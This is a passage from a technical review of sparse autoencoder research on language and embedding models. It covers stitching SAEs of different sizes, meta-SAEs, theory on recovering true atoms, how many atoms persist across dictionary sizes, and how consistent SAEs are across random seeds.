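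Their eight main SAEs use activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. Each has twice as many latents as the one before:

| Latents | Average active (L0) | Squared error | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.876 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.937 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.949 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.958 |
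| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.963 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.967 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.970 |

The last column shows how well GPT-2 predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the reconstruction does no better than using the average activation every time. Leask and colleagues also compared two Gemma Scope SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

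### Moving latents from one SAE to another

An SAE's output is a constant plus one contribution from each latent, so researchers can move a latent, with its encoder weights and its atom, without retraining anything. If the stitched SAE takes the latents in set A from one SAE and those in set B from another, its reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ (over A) + Σ z′ⱼd′ⱼ (over B) + αc + (1 − α)c′

where α is the fraction of latents that come from the first SAE. The constants c and c′ turned out to be nearly identical, so the way they are blended hardly matters.

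Adding a latent from one SAE to another helps if it supplies something the second SAE lacks, but if both have it, the stitched SAE adds the same contribution twice. Leask and colleagues added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE separately to the 768-latent SAE and compared the change in reconstruction error with the latent's highest cosine similarity to any of the 768 atoms. Latents with a similarity below about 0.7, which they called novel latents, tended to lower the error. Those above 0.7, which they called reconstruction latents, tended to raise it.

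A simple case shows why the crossover might fall near 0.7. Suppose the input is exactly the transplanted atom e, and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as well as it can from its closest atom d, which has a cosine of q with e. The best weight for d is q, which leaves a squared error of 1 − q². Adding e at full strength makes the reconstruction e + qd, which overshoots by qd and has a squared error of q². The addition reduces the error only if q² < 1 − q², so q must be below about 0.71.

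The smaller SAE can also combine several atoms. Three perpendicular atoms that each have a cosine of 0.41 with e can together account for half of e's squared length, and the crossover is then at 0.41. This may be why Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for Gemma, where the smaller SAE has 16,384 atoms to combine. The cosine with the single nearest atom is therefore only a rough guide to whether a latent is new.

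### What the smaller SAE lacked

Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) had no match above 0.7 in the 768-latent SAE. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the two SAEs.

One of these latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest atoms in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from its average of 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across all 657 latents.

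The random start cannot account for most of these unmatched latents. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents matched above 0.7, leaving only 6% unmatched. Leask and colleagues' 43% figure measures what the smaller SAE lacked, so it does not show how many of the smaller SAE's atoms survived in the larger one. All 768 could have exact counterparts there, and the larger SAE would still have room for another 768.

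The smaller SAE is incomplete only at roughly the level of sparsity used here. In principle, 768 independent atoms can rebuild a 768-dimensional activation almost exactly if any number of them may be active. All eight GPT-2 SAEs used the same sparsity penalty coefficient, 8 × 10⁻⁵. Adding novel latents lowered the error but raised L0, and weakening the penalty would normally have both effects without any new latents. It is unclear which of the 657 latents would still count as novel if the smaller SAE had used a weaker penalty.

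To swap the reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose atoms had a cosine similarity above the threshold. In each connected group, they then replaced all the latents from the smaller SAE with all those from the larger one. A group might contain one latent from the smaller SAE and two from the larger, as in feature splitting. Some groups must contain more latents from the larger SAE than from the smaller, since 879 latents in the larger SAE had matches among only 768 atoms in the smaller.

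They moved in four stages from the 768-latent SAE to the one with 12,288, by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. On average, both steps lowered the error, and the swaps also lowered L0. But measured individually, most swaps raised the error, although almost all lowered L0. These results are compatible because latents in the larger SAE learned to work together, so a swap that raises the error by itself may lower it once the related latents are in place. A few large improvements could also outweigh many small losses.

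### Blue squares

Some latents in the larger SAE were close to several latents in the smaller one. This pattern is produced by composition, where one latent represents a combination that previously needed two or more, but not by feature splitting.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and represent the blue square with only one.

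Suppose the directions for blue and square, b and s, are perpendicular unit vectors, and the input is b + s. The combined atom (b + s)/√2 lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41 without changing the reconstruction, as the diagonal atom did in the earlier two-dimensional example. The penalty is therefore lower with the nine combined latents, even though they add no information.

Dictionary size matters because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, and adding ten textures raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000. A small dictionary has to reuse the parts, while a large one has room for latents that represent the most common combinations. Dorrell's analysis considers the limit of this tendency.

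Composition differs from absorption because neither feature implies the other, since blue things can be any shape and squares can be any colour. Composition also works less well when the strengths of the two features vary. For the input 2b + s, the combined latent leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained, while separate latents can still rebuild the input exactly. Whether the combined latent is worthwhile then depends on how heavily training penalizes activity compared with error.

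The nine combined atoms still reflect the six parts. The difference between "blue square" and "blue circle" is the same as the difference between "red square" and "red circle", so the nine atoms span only five dimensions. A second dictionary trained on those nine atoms, which represents each one as a combination of two parts, could recover the six original parts.

### Autoencoders trained on atoms

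Leask and colleagues applied this idea to real SAEs. A meta-SAE is an SAE whose training inputs are another SAE's atoms instead of a network's activations. Its own latents are called meta-latents, and it approximates each atom as

dᵢ ≈ u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + …

where the m's are the meta-latents' directions and most of the weights u are zero.

They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 atoms of one GPT-2 SAE. They used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. Here the average was four meta-latents per atom. There were more than 21 atoms for every meta-latent, so the meta-SAE could not give each atom its own meta-latent and had to find directions that many atoms share.

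The best-known example of this decomposition is a latent that responds to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents correspond to science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents of a rugby latent include sports activities, sports leagues, words starting with R, and references to Ireland. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

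To test whether such decompositions make sense more generally, Leask and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked which of five latent descriptions fitted them best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly selected latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

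This test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers described random latents. Knowing that a latent relates to science and Germany is enough to distinguish an Einstein latent from a punctuation latent, but not from a Max Planck latent. The answer may also have leaked into the meta-latents' descriptions, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each one using the descriptions and top examples of the latents on which that meta-latent was active, including the latent being tested. The result shows that meta-latents carry recognizable information about a latent's subject, but not that they are its components.

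The meta-latents also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of similar size, especially the one with 3,072 latents. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest atom from an ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. The large SAE's atoms are therefore approximately sums of atoms that a smaller SAE learns from activations. Either composition or splitting could explain this. If three narrow base64 atoms all lie near the old broad one, a meta-SAE would probably learn a direction close to the broad atom.

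### Whether a sum of parts is divisible

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the atoms. If the unexplained part of each atom is perpendicular to its reconstruction, a typical atom has a cosine of about 0.74 with its reconstruction. This is just above the 0.7 threshold, so the sum of the meta-latents would count as the same atom.

This fit is too good to be due to chance. The best four atoms from a random dictionary of 2,304 would explain only about 5% of the squared length of a random direction in 768 dimensions. Training the dictionary on the directions would raise that figure somewhat, but 55% is still strong evidence that the atoms share structure.

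The unexplained part might consist of further parts that a larger meta-SAE would find. It might also be a direction that the network uses only for Einstein. In that case, the latent would be divisible even though the network has an indivisible Einstein feature, because the latent would combine that feature with the more general ones that usually accompany it. Dorrell's analysis gives a reason to expect such mixtures, because an SAE reduces its activity by building general features into the atoms of specific ones.

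A direction that several atoms share also need not be a component of them. Suppose a network has an indivisible direction for each of 100 scientists, and any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5 because the scientists appear in similar contexts. The average of the 100 directions then has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them. A meta-SAE could learn that average, which a researcher might label "scientist", and use it to explain about half of each atom's squared norm. The same geometry would arise if each atom were the sum of a scientist feature and a personal one.

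The activations could help distinguish these cases. If the amount of "scientist" in them varies independently of the part specific to Einstein, or if later layers respond to the scientist direction by itself, the network uses it as a separate quantity. A meta-SAE uses only the finished atoms, so it cannot use this evidence. The examples also give some reason for caution. Mobile phones and operating systems are plausible components of the Android latent, but Californian cities look more like an association.

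Stitching and meta-SAEs can also classify the same latent in ways that seem to conflict. A latent made of four equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine of 0.5 with each part. If a smaller SAE contained all four parts, the 0.7 threshold would still classify the combined latent as novel, although the smaller SAE could already represent it. Most latents below 0.7 lowered the error when added to the 768-latent SAE, so such cases were probably uncommon there. They could be more common between large SAEs, which have room for more combinations. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 classifies more of them as reconstruction latents, but a latent can then qualify while sharing only 16% of its squared length with its nearest match.

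The research group EleutherAI took the meta-SAE result as a sign that SAE features can be "somewhat arbitrary". That goes further than the decomposition supports. A latent that can be decomposed may not be a basic unit, but the data and training objective can still determine it, so that training arrives at the same compound every time. In Leask and colleagues' own comparison, 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size.

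### Training against decomposition

If atoms can be decomposed mainly because the training objective rewards combinations, a different objective should make them harder to decompose. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tested this by training an SAE and a meta-SAE together. The SAE's loss includes an extra penalty,

λ₂ · (1/m) · Σ exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of atom dᵢ, and σ² sets how close a reconstruction must be to count. Each term is near 1 if the meta-SAE rebuilds the atom well and near 0 if it fails. Training alternates between updating the SAE, which moves its atoms away from their reconstructions, and updating the meta-SAE, which tries to catch up.

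Levinson used 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents on activations from GPT-2 Large. At the best setting, the average strength of correlation between the firing of pairs of latents fell by 7.5%, and an automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248. The squared error rose by 9.3%, though the effect on the language model's predictions was small. With the strongest penalty, latents fired together more than in the ordinary SAE, and the error rose by 13% to 20%. Levinson's explanation is that too strong a penalty separates atoms whose shared geometry reflects real structure in the data.

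These gains are modest. Only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. The 7.5% reduction in average correlation also depends on which ordinary SAE is the baseline. The one used averaged 0.00227, but four others averaged about 0.00215, and the jointly trained SAE's value of about 0.00210 is only around 2% below that.

In one example, the ordinary SAE had a single latent that responded to both senses of "too", while the jointly trained SAE had separate latents for "excessively" and "also". This split separates unrelated meanings of one word, whereas decomposing the Einstein latent separates properties of one person. The new latents also scored lower on automated interpretability, at 0.681 and 0.174, compared with 0.727 for the original. Levinson accepts that Einstein may still deserve his own latent, so being decomposable is not always a fault.

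### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods neither find canonical units nor identify the right dictionary size, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models, both small, and no SAEs as large as those in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. An earlier workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, reports the same division into novel and reconstruction latents for Pythia-410M, which is also small.

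They recommend training SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task, such as detecting a concept, removing it or steering the model's output. In one experiment, a simple classifier used a single latent to predict a property of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review. Accuracy changed irregularly with dictionary size, and the pattern differed across eight datasets. Accuracy should have improved more consistently if larger dictionaries were steadily approaching one correct list of features, although a single latent may also be a poor detector for a concept that a large SAE has split across several latents.

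They also tried Targeted Probe Perturbation, which deletes the latents most relevant to one concept and checks whether classifiers for other concepts still work. Scores generally fell as the dictionaries grew, though not at every step. This is weaker evidence about the effect of size because Chanin later found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, that the metric is unreliable at its standard settings and recommended against using it to evaluate SAEs.

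## Features that persist from small dictionaries to large ones

The stitching study mainly looked for a larger SAE's latents in a smaller one. Peng and colleagues instead looked for a small SAE's atoms in every larger one. They also derived a theory that predicts which atoms should reappear.

### One exact dictionary

Their postulate is that a network builds its representation of every text x from one fixed dictionary:

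f(x) = A·z(x)

Here f(x) is the vector the network produces, A contains M true atoms of length one, and z(x) has at most K non-zero weights, none of them negative. A must satisfy the lower bound in the restricted isometry property for codes with up to 2K non-zero weights, so two different K-sparse codes never produce the same vector. The postulate is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions and add them together.

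The classical uniqueness theorems compare A with dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. The first theorem of Peng and colleagues also covers rivals that trade one for the other. It assumes that the inputs use every set of K atoms, with weights that vary freely within each set. Suppose a rival dictionary reproduces every f(x) exactly and satisfies the same kind of condition. It must then be A itself, apart from the order of the atoms, if any of these conditions holds:

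- It has M atoms and uses at most K per input.
- It uses fewer than K atoms per input, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than M atoms and uses fewer than 2K per input.

A itself meets neither of the last two conditions, so no such rival exists. Removing even one atom therefore makes some inputs need at least twice as many atoms. For example, with K = 1 in the earlier three-atom dictionary, removing the diagonal atom makes inputs along the diagonal need two atoms instead of one.

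The second condition is consistent with Dorrell's analysis, in which a large enough dictionary has a separate atom for almost every input, because such a dictionary needs an unlimited number of atoms and the theorem covers only finite dictionaries. The theorem also doesn't cover dictionaries that have more than M atoms and use K or more per input. Adding any extra direction to A produces such a dictionary, so an oversized SAE could contain all the true atoms along with meaningless ones.

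### The recovery principle

M is unknown and probably very large, so a practical SAE is likely to have too few atoms. The second theorem describes what such an SAE learns. Let pᵢ be the share of training inputs in which true atom i is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. The total frequency of everything beyond the m most common atoms is

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

A well-trained dictionary of m atoms recovers atom i whenever

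pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some learned atom points in nearly the same direction as atom i, and that its latent, with a suitable cutoff, fires on nearly the same inputs. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover a growing list of true atoms, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle.

The argument starts from a dictionary containing just the m most common true atoms. It makes mistakes only on inputs that contain rarer atoms, so its average squared error is at most K·T(m). Peng and colleagues assume that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, so the learned dictionary's error is also at most a multiple of T(m). If atom i's frequency is much higher than this bound, the dictionary must accurately reconstruct most of the inputs containing it. The proof then shows that accurately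 reconstructing all combinations of K true atoms takes K learned atoms that span nearly the same subspace. Comparing overlapping sets isolates atom i, much as in the classical proof.

The theorem also requires that every input has exactly K active atoms, with weights spread over their whole range, and that no atom occurs only alongside some other atom. The SAE's k must equal K, which nobody knows for a real network.

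The guarantee is weak even when all this holds. Suppose frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i². The tail T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition becomes

1/i² ≥ C/m, or i ≤ √(m/C)

The guarantee covers on the order of √m atoms. For m = 4,096 and C = 1, that is 64 atoms, or 1.6% of the dictionary. For a general exponent α above 1, the number grows as m^(1−1/α). With the same m and C, that gives about 256 atoms for α = 3 and about two for α = 1.1.

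The choices made in the proof also put the constant C above 10³⁰⁰⁰ for K = 32, so at any realistic frequencies the theorem guarantees nothing for a dictionary smaller than M. Peng and colleagues say that their bound is not tight, and in their simulations SAEs recovered a much larger share of the true atoms than the bound guarantees. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect common atoms at every dictionary size, but experiments are needed to find out how many.

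### Following atoms through larger SAEs

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. These were gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. They collected about 90 million texts from 13 datasets, including search queries and encyclopedia passages, and trained nine TopK SAEs on each model's vectors. The number of latents doubled from each SAE to the next, and k rose in steps:

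| Latents | k |
|---|---|
| 512 to 4,096 | 32 |
| 8,192 to 32,768 | 64 |
| 65,536 and 131,072 | 128 |

Each SAE was matched one-to-one with every larger SAE separately, using a cosine threshold of 0.7. An atom counts as persistent if it has a partner in all the larger SAEs. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of Gemini atoms and 69.4% of Nemotron atoms persisted across five larger sizes. Matching latents by the correlation of their activations instead gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

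The Gemini figure corresponds to 2,974 atoms at dictionary size 4,096, compared with 64 from the power-law formula. The number of atoms also grows faster than the square root of dictionary size, which would multiply it by about 2.8 for each eightfold increase. It rose from 303 at size 512 to 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768.

As a same-size comparison, Peng and colleagues retrained three of the Gemini SAEs from another seed. They also trained versions with k = 128 and looked for those atoms in the original larger SAEs:

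| Latents | Persistent, original k | Matched after same-size retraining | Persistent, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 91.8% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 87.0% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 54.5% | 39.3% |

At 512 latents, retraining at the same size reproduces nearly all the atoms, but many of them have no match in larger dictionaries, so size clearly matters. At 32,768, nearly half the atoms fail to match even when the size stays the same, so the low persistence is little evidence of an effect of size. The comparison is rough because an atom must match in two to eight other SAEs to count as persistent, but in only one to count as reproduced by retraining, although larger SAEs also contain more possible matches.

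The theory also predicts that common latents persist more often than rare ones. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs. The tendency of common latents to persist fits the recovery principle, but common latents also have more training examples, which should make their directions more repeatable under almost any theory.

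### Overlap between training datasets

If the true atoms belong to the network, SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both collections. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on the full collection and on four subsets: the Wikipedia-based datasets, the other datasets, and two random groups. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of collections.

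The baseline was principal components analysis (PCA). At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%, so similar data do not automatically produce matching directions.

PCA is an easy baseline to beat because a small change in the data can rotate two directions that explain nearly the same amount of variance. Some of the SAE comparisons also involved overlapping data, since the full collection contains all four subsets. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds would be a harder baseline. In the Gemini retraining, 87.0% of atoms matched at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768, so seed differences may explain a good part of the mismatch at 16,384.

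### Parent features that vanish and return

Dorrell's analysis predicts that an optimal dictionary should not keep a parent latent that fires on all of its children's inputs. Peng and colleagues' third theorem predicts the opposite for large enough dictionaries. It applies to families of one parent feature and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the dictionary contains a separate latent for each of the three features, and each latent fires on nearly the same inputs as its feature.

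The two analyses differ because Dorrell's objective puts an L1 penalty on all activity, while the one Peng and colleagues use lets an SAE activate up to K latents without penalty. Peng and colleagues also allow a child to be stronger than its parent, and on inputs where it is, the rewriting behind absorption would require a negative weight. The theorem guarantees when the latents fire but not their exact directions, because a child's atom can lose some of the parent's direction without changing which latents are active.

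Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on word prefixes, places and biological species. For prefixes, they embedded 200,000 common English words one at a time. For each first letter and each two-letter beginning, they chose the latent and cutoff that best identified the matching words in half the list, then tested them on the other half. The places test used continents and countries, and the species test used classification levels from kingdom to genus. At every level of all three hierarchies, average accuracy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

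For some letters, accuracy for the parent fell as the SAE grew and then recovered. The Gemini latent that best detected words beginning with "a" shows the pattern. The last four columns give the share of words with each beginning on which it fired:

| Latents | k | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

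In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those words instead. The largest SAE had both similar specific latents and a general one.

Peng and colleagues describe a small SAE's atoms as "molecules" made from several true atoms. Using the largest SAE's atoms as stand-ins for the true ones, they found that the "ab" atom in the SAE with 2,048 latents was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" atom plus 0.36 times its "a" atom. Another molecule, from the SAE with 4,096 latents, responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise, for which the largest SAE had separate latents.

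A dictionary with too few latents can produce such molecules, as in the earlier example of dogs (the parent) and their breeds (the children). If the dictionary has only one latent for the family, the best choice is a broad one. If it has as many latents as there are children, the best choice is for each latent to combine the parent with one child. With one more latent, the dictionary can represent the parent and every child separately.

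Having few active latents has a similar effect, because a latent that combines "a" with "ab" frees one of the k active latents to represent something else, as absorption does. Freeing one helps less at k = 128 than at k = 32.

The second explanation seems to matter more. When Peng and colleagues trained the smaller SAEs with k = 128, the dip in parent accuracy disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. This also weakens the evidence that larger dictionaries bring parent latents back, because k had quadrupled by the time the "a" latent returned. However, the control used sizes of 512, 4,096 and 32,768, and skipped 2,048.

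The largest Gemini SAE contained many other apparent hierarchies, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. A search of its activations found 114,762 parent-child pairs. These pairs do not refute Dorrell's condition, even if we ignore the difference in objective. The search accepted pairs in which the parent was active on somewhat more than 70% of the child's inputs, so the child could sometimes be active without the parent. A few strong exceptions of this kind are enough for a pair to satisfy his condition.

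### Choosing the number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show why too low a limit produces mixtures. Their proof considers two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may be active on each input. The proof lets the strengths vary, but the idea is easiest to see when both equal 1. Let one atom point along f₂, and tilt the other from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle φ. If f₁ occurs alone on a share P₁ of inputs and both features occur on a share P₁₂, the average squared error is

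P₁ · sin²φ + P₁₂ · (1 − sin 2φ)

For a small tilt φ, the first term rises by about P₁φ², while the second falls by about 2P₁₂φ. The fall is larger than the rise when φ is small enough, so some mixing lowers the error if the features ever occur together. If f₁ is three times as likely to occur alone as with f₂, the best tilt is about 17 degrees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, yet this mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would mean rejecting the correct one.

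Errors caused by setting L0 too low can also persist after L0 is raised. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, but many latents remained wrong when L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11.

The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. An SAE with 25 latents can represent only half of the 50 features. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features are active, and the SAE's latents were cleanest when L0 was near that number. By the same reasoning, k = 128 may be too high for an SAE with 512 or 4,096 latents, which could explain why persistence fell in the Gemini control. However, the same increase in k eliminated the splitting of prefixes.

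Both effects are possible because the same limit may not suit every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B, where an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed. The recovery theorem assumes the same K at every dictionary size, so it doesn't account for this.

For real networks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. Atoms that contain pieces of the same features should be more similar, and in the artificial data this average was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point were also best at predicting labelled properties of text from a few latents. The average can stay flat over a wide range of L0, so they recommend it more for ruling out L0 values that are too low than for finding an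 exact optimum.

### The stitching study compared like for like

At first glance, persistence of around 70% seems to contradict the report by Leask and colleagues that 43% of a larger SAE's latents had no close match in a smaller one. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Peng and colleagues | Leask and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Two embedding models | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B |
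| Each input | One vector per text | One vector per token |
| Active latents | 32 to 128, rising with size | About 35 to 44 |
| Cosine threshold | 0.7 | 0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma |
| Matching | One-to-one | Best cosine |
| Direction | Small SAE's atoms found in all larger ones | Large SAE's atoms missing from a smaller one |
| Main figure | 72.6% and 69.4% found | 43% missing (GPT-2) |

The direction of comparison is enough to reconcile the figures. The 2,974 persistent Gemini atoms make up 72.6% of the SAE with 4,096 latents, but their partners make up only 2.3% of the SAE with 131,072. Most features in a small dictionary can therefore persist in a larger one even when the small dictionary lacks most of the larger one's features.

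Persistence may also depend on the inputs. An embedding summarizes a whole text, while a token's activation also carries information about the current word and the prediction of the next. Peng and colleagues name activations inside language models as a natural next test, so the 70% persistence rate may not hold for GPT-2 latents.

Sparsity is another likely source of difference. Leask and colleagues' two Gemma SAEs, both from layer 12, averaged 43.4 and 41.5 active latents. For SAEs on that layer, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure was lowest at 200 or more active latents. If that minimum marks the right number, both SAEs had far too few, and some of their atoms were probably mixtures.

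The more serious disagreement is over whether larger SAEs would produce indivisible units. Leask and colleagues doubt it, because they found that latents in large SAEs often decompose into parts. Peng and colleagues expect such compounds to separate when the SAE has enough latents and enough of them can be active. As evidence, they compared the Gemini atoms that best detected prefixes beginning with "a". The median cosine between these atoms fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, as expected if the shared "a" direction had moved into its own atom. But k also doubled between those sizes. Training meta-SAEs on SAEs that vary in size and k separately would test the two views more directly.

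### Stable atoms that could still be compounds

Persistence is a weaker criterion than the name suggests, because an atom's partners in different SAEs need not match each other. At the 0.7 threshold, partners on opposite sides of an atom could be perpendicular to each other, and the atom would still count as persistent even though the two larger SAEs had learned unrelated directions. Requiring the partners to match each other as well would rule this out.

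A compound can also persist if its parts always occur together. One latent in the largest Gemini SAE responds to the standard sentence on food labels about percent daily values and a 2,000-calorie diet. The sentence contains several ideas, but if the training texts always repeat it whole, SAEs of many sizes could learn it as a single atom. The recovery theorem excludes such cases by assuming that any two atoms sometimes occur apart.

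Common atoms should persist if the postulate is true, but their persistence does not prove it. If the texts form dense clusters around popular subjects, SAEs of different sizes could all learn directions towards those clusters, even if the network does not build its vectors from a fixed list of parts.

About 11,000 latents in the largest SAE for the Gemini embedding model had a counterpart in the largest SAE for the Nemotron embedding model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that different networks may share the same underlying features. The shared latents could also reflect regularities in the texts, which is hard to rule out because both SAEs learned from almost the same collection.

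## Retraining at the same size from a different random start

An atom that depends on the random start is unlikely to reappear in a larger SAE, because the larger SAE also starts from new random weights. Peng and colleagues' retraining test suggests that such atoms become more common as dictionaries grow.

Estimates of the share of latents with no match in a second run vary widely. The share was 6% in Leask and colleagues' small GPT-2 SAEs and 70% in a much larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

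### Shared latents and orphans

The Llama figure comes from Paulo and Belrose, who did most of their tests on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of its sixth feedforward layer, using the same 8 billion tokens. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by atoms. Only 42% of latents were shared under their strict criterion, which both pairings must meet, and they call the rest orphans. The similarities formed two fairly distinct groups, one high and one low.

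On Llama 3 8B, they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer, and 30% of the latents were shared.

They also trained seven more Pythia SAEs, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. If that pattern continues, every new SAE will contain latents that no other SAE has, though nine SAEs are too few to tell what value the share approaches.

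Many orphans are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each latent, then scored how well the explanation predicted which texts activate it. One latent activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its closest available match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared latents had better explanations on average, but a single run can still miss features a researcher would want to know about.

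Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs fell as they added latents or raised k, and rose with longer training. They concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. But part of the decline with size may be due to training time. If the dictionary doubles and k stays fixed, the average latent fires half as often, so it learns from fewer examples.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether training has gone on long enough. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. The error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between atoms from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

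On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain the 94% match rate in the stitching study, which used an L1 penalty and far fewer latents. Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, the less repeatable type, to follow atoms across sizes.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, even though different runs could absorb different features. Their reason is that absorption gets worse with longer training, while overlap between seeds improves.

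### An average similarity of 0.80

Song and colleagues reported a more hopeful result on language-model activations. With suitable architecture and settings, their TopK SAEs reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms from different seeds. They argue that researchers should aim for consistency and report it routinely.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure, since a high average can hide many poor matches. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report both the average match and the share of latents that match well for the same SAEs. The average best cosine was 0.79, close to Song and colleagues' result, but only 64% of latents had a match above 0.7 in both of the other seeds.

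The training setup probably matters as well. Song and colleagues chose theirs with consistency in mind, whereas Paulo and Belrose used large dictionaries, which lower the overlap. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, average similarity was 0.72 among latents whose encoder and atom pointed to the same partner, and 0.33 among the rest, so those SAEs would probably have fallen short of 0.80 by Song and colleagues' measure too.

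### How often each latent comes back

With only two runs, a latent either matches or it doesn't, and there is no telling whether a third run would agree. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Each had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and learned from a billion tokens' worth of activations at layer 7 of GPT-2. They took the latents of one SAE and estimated a reappearance probability for each:

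p = (number of other SAEs containing an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

A latent is stable if p is at least 0.95, meaning it has a match in 91 or more of the other 95 SAEs. It is unstable if p is at most 0.05, meaning it has four matches or fewer. In total, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The remaining 38% had matches in 5 to 90 of the other SAEs.

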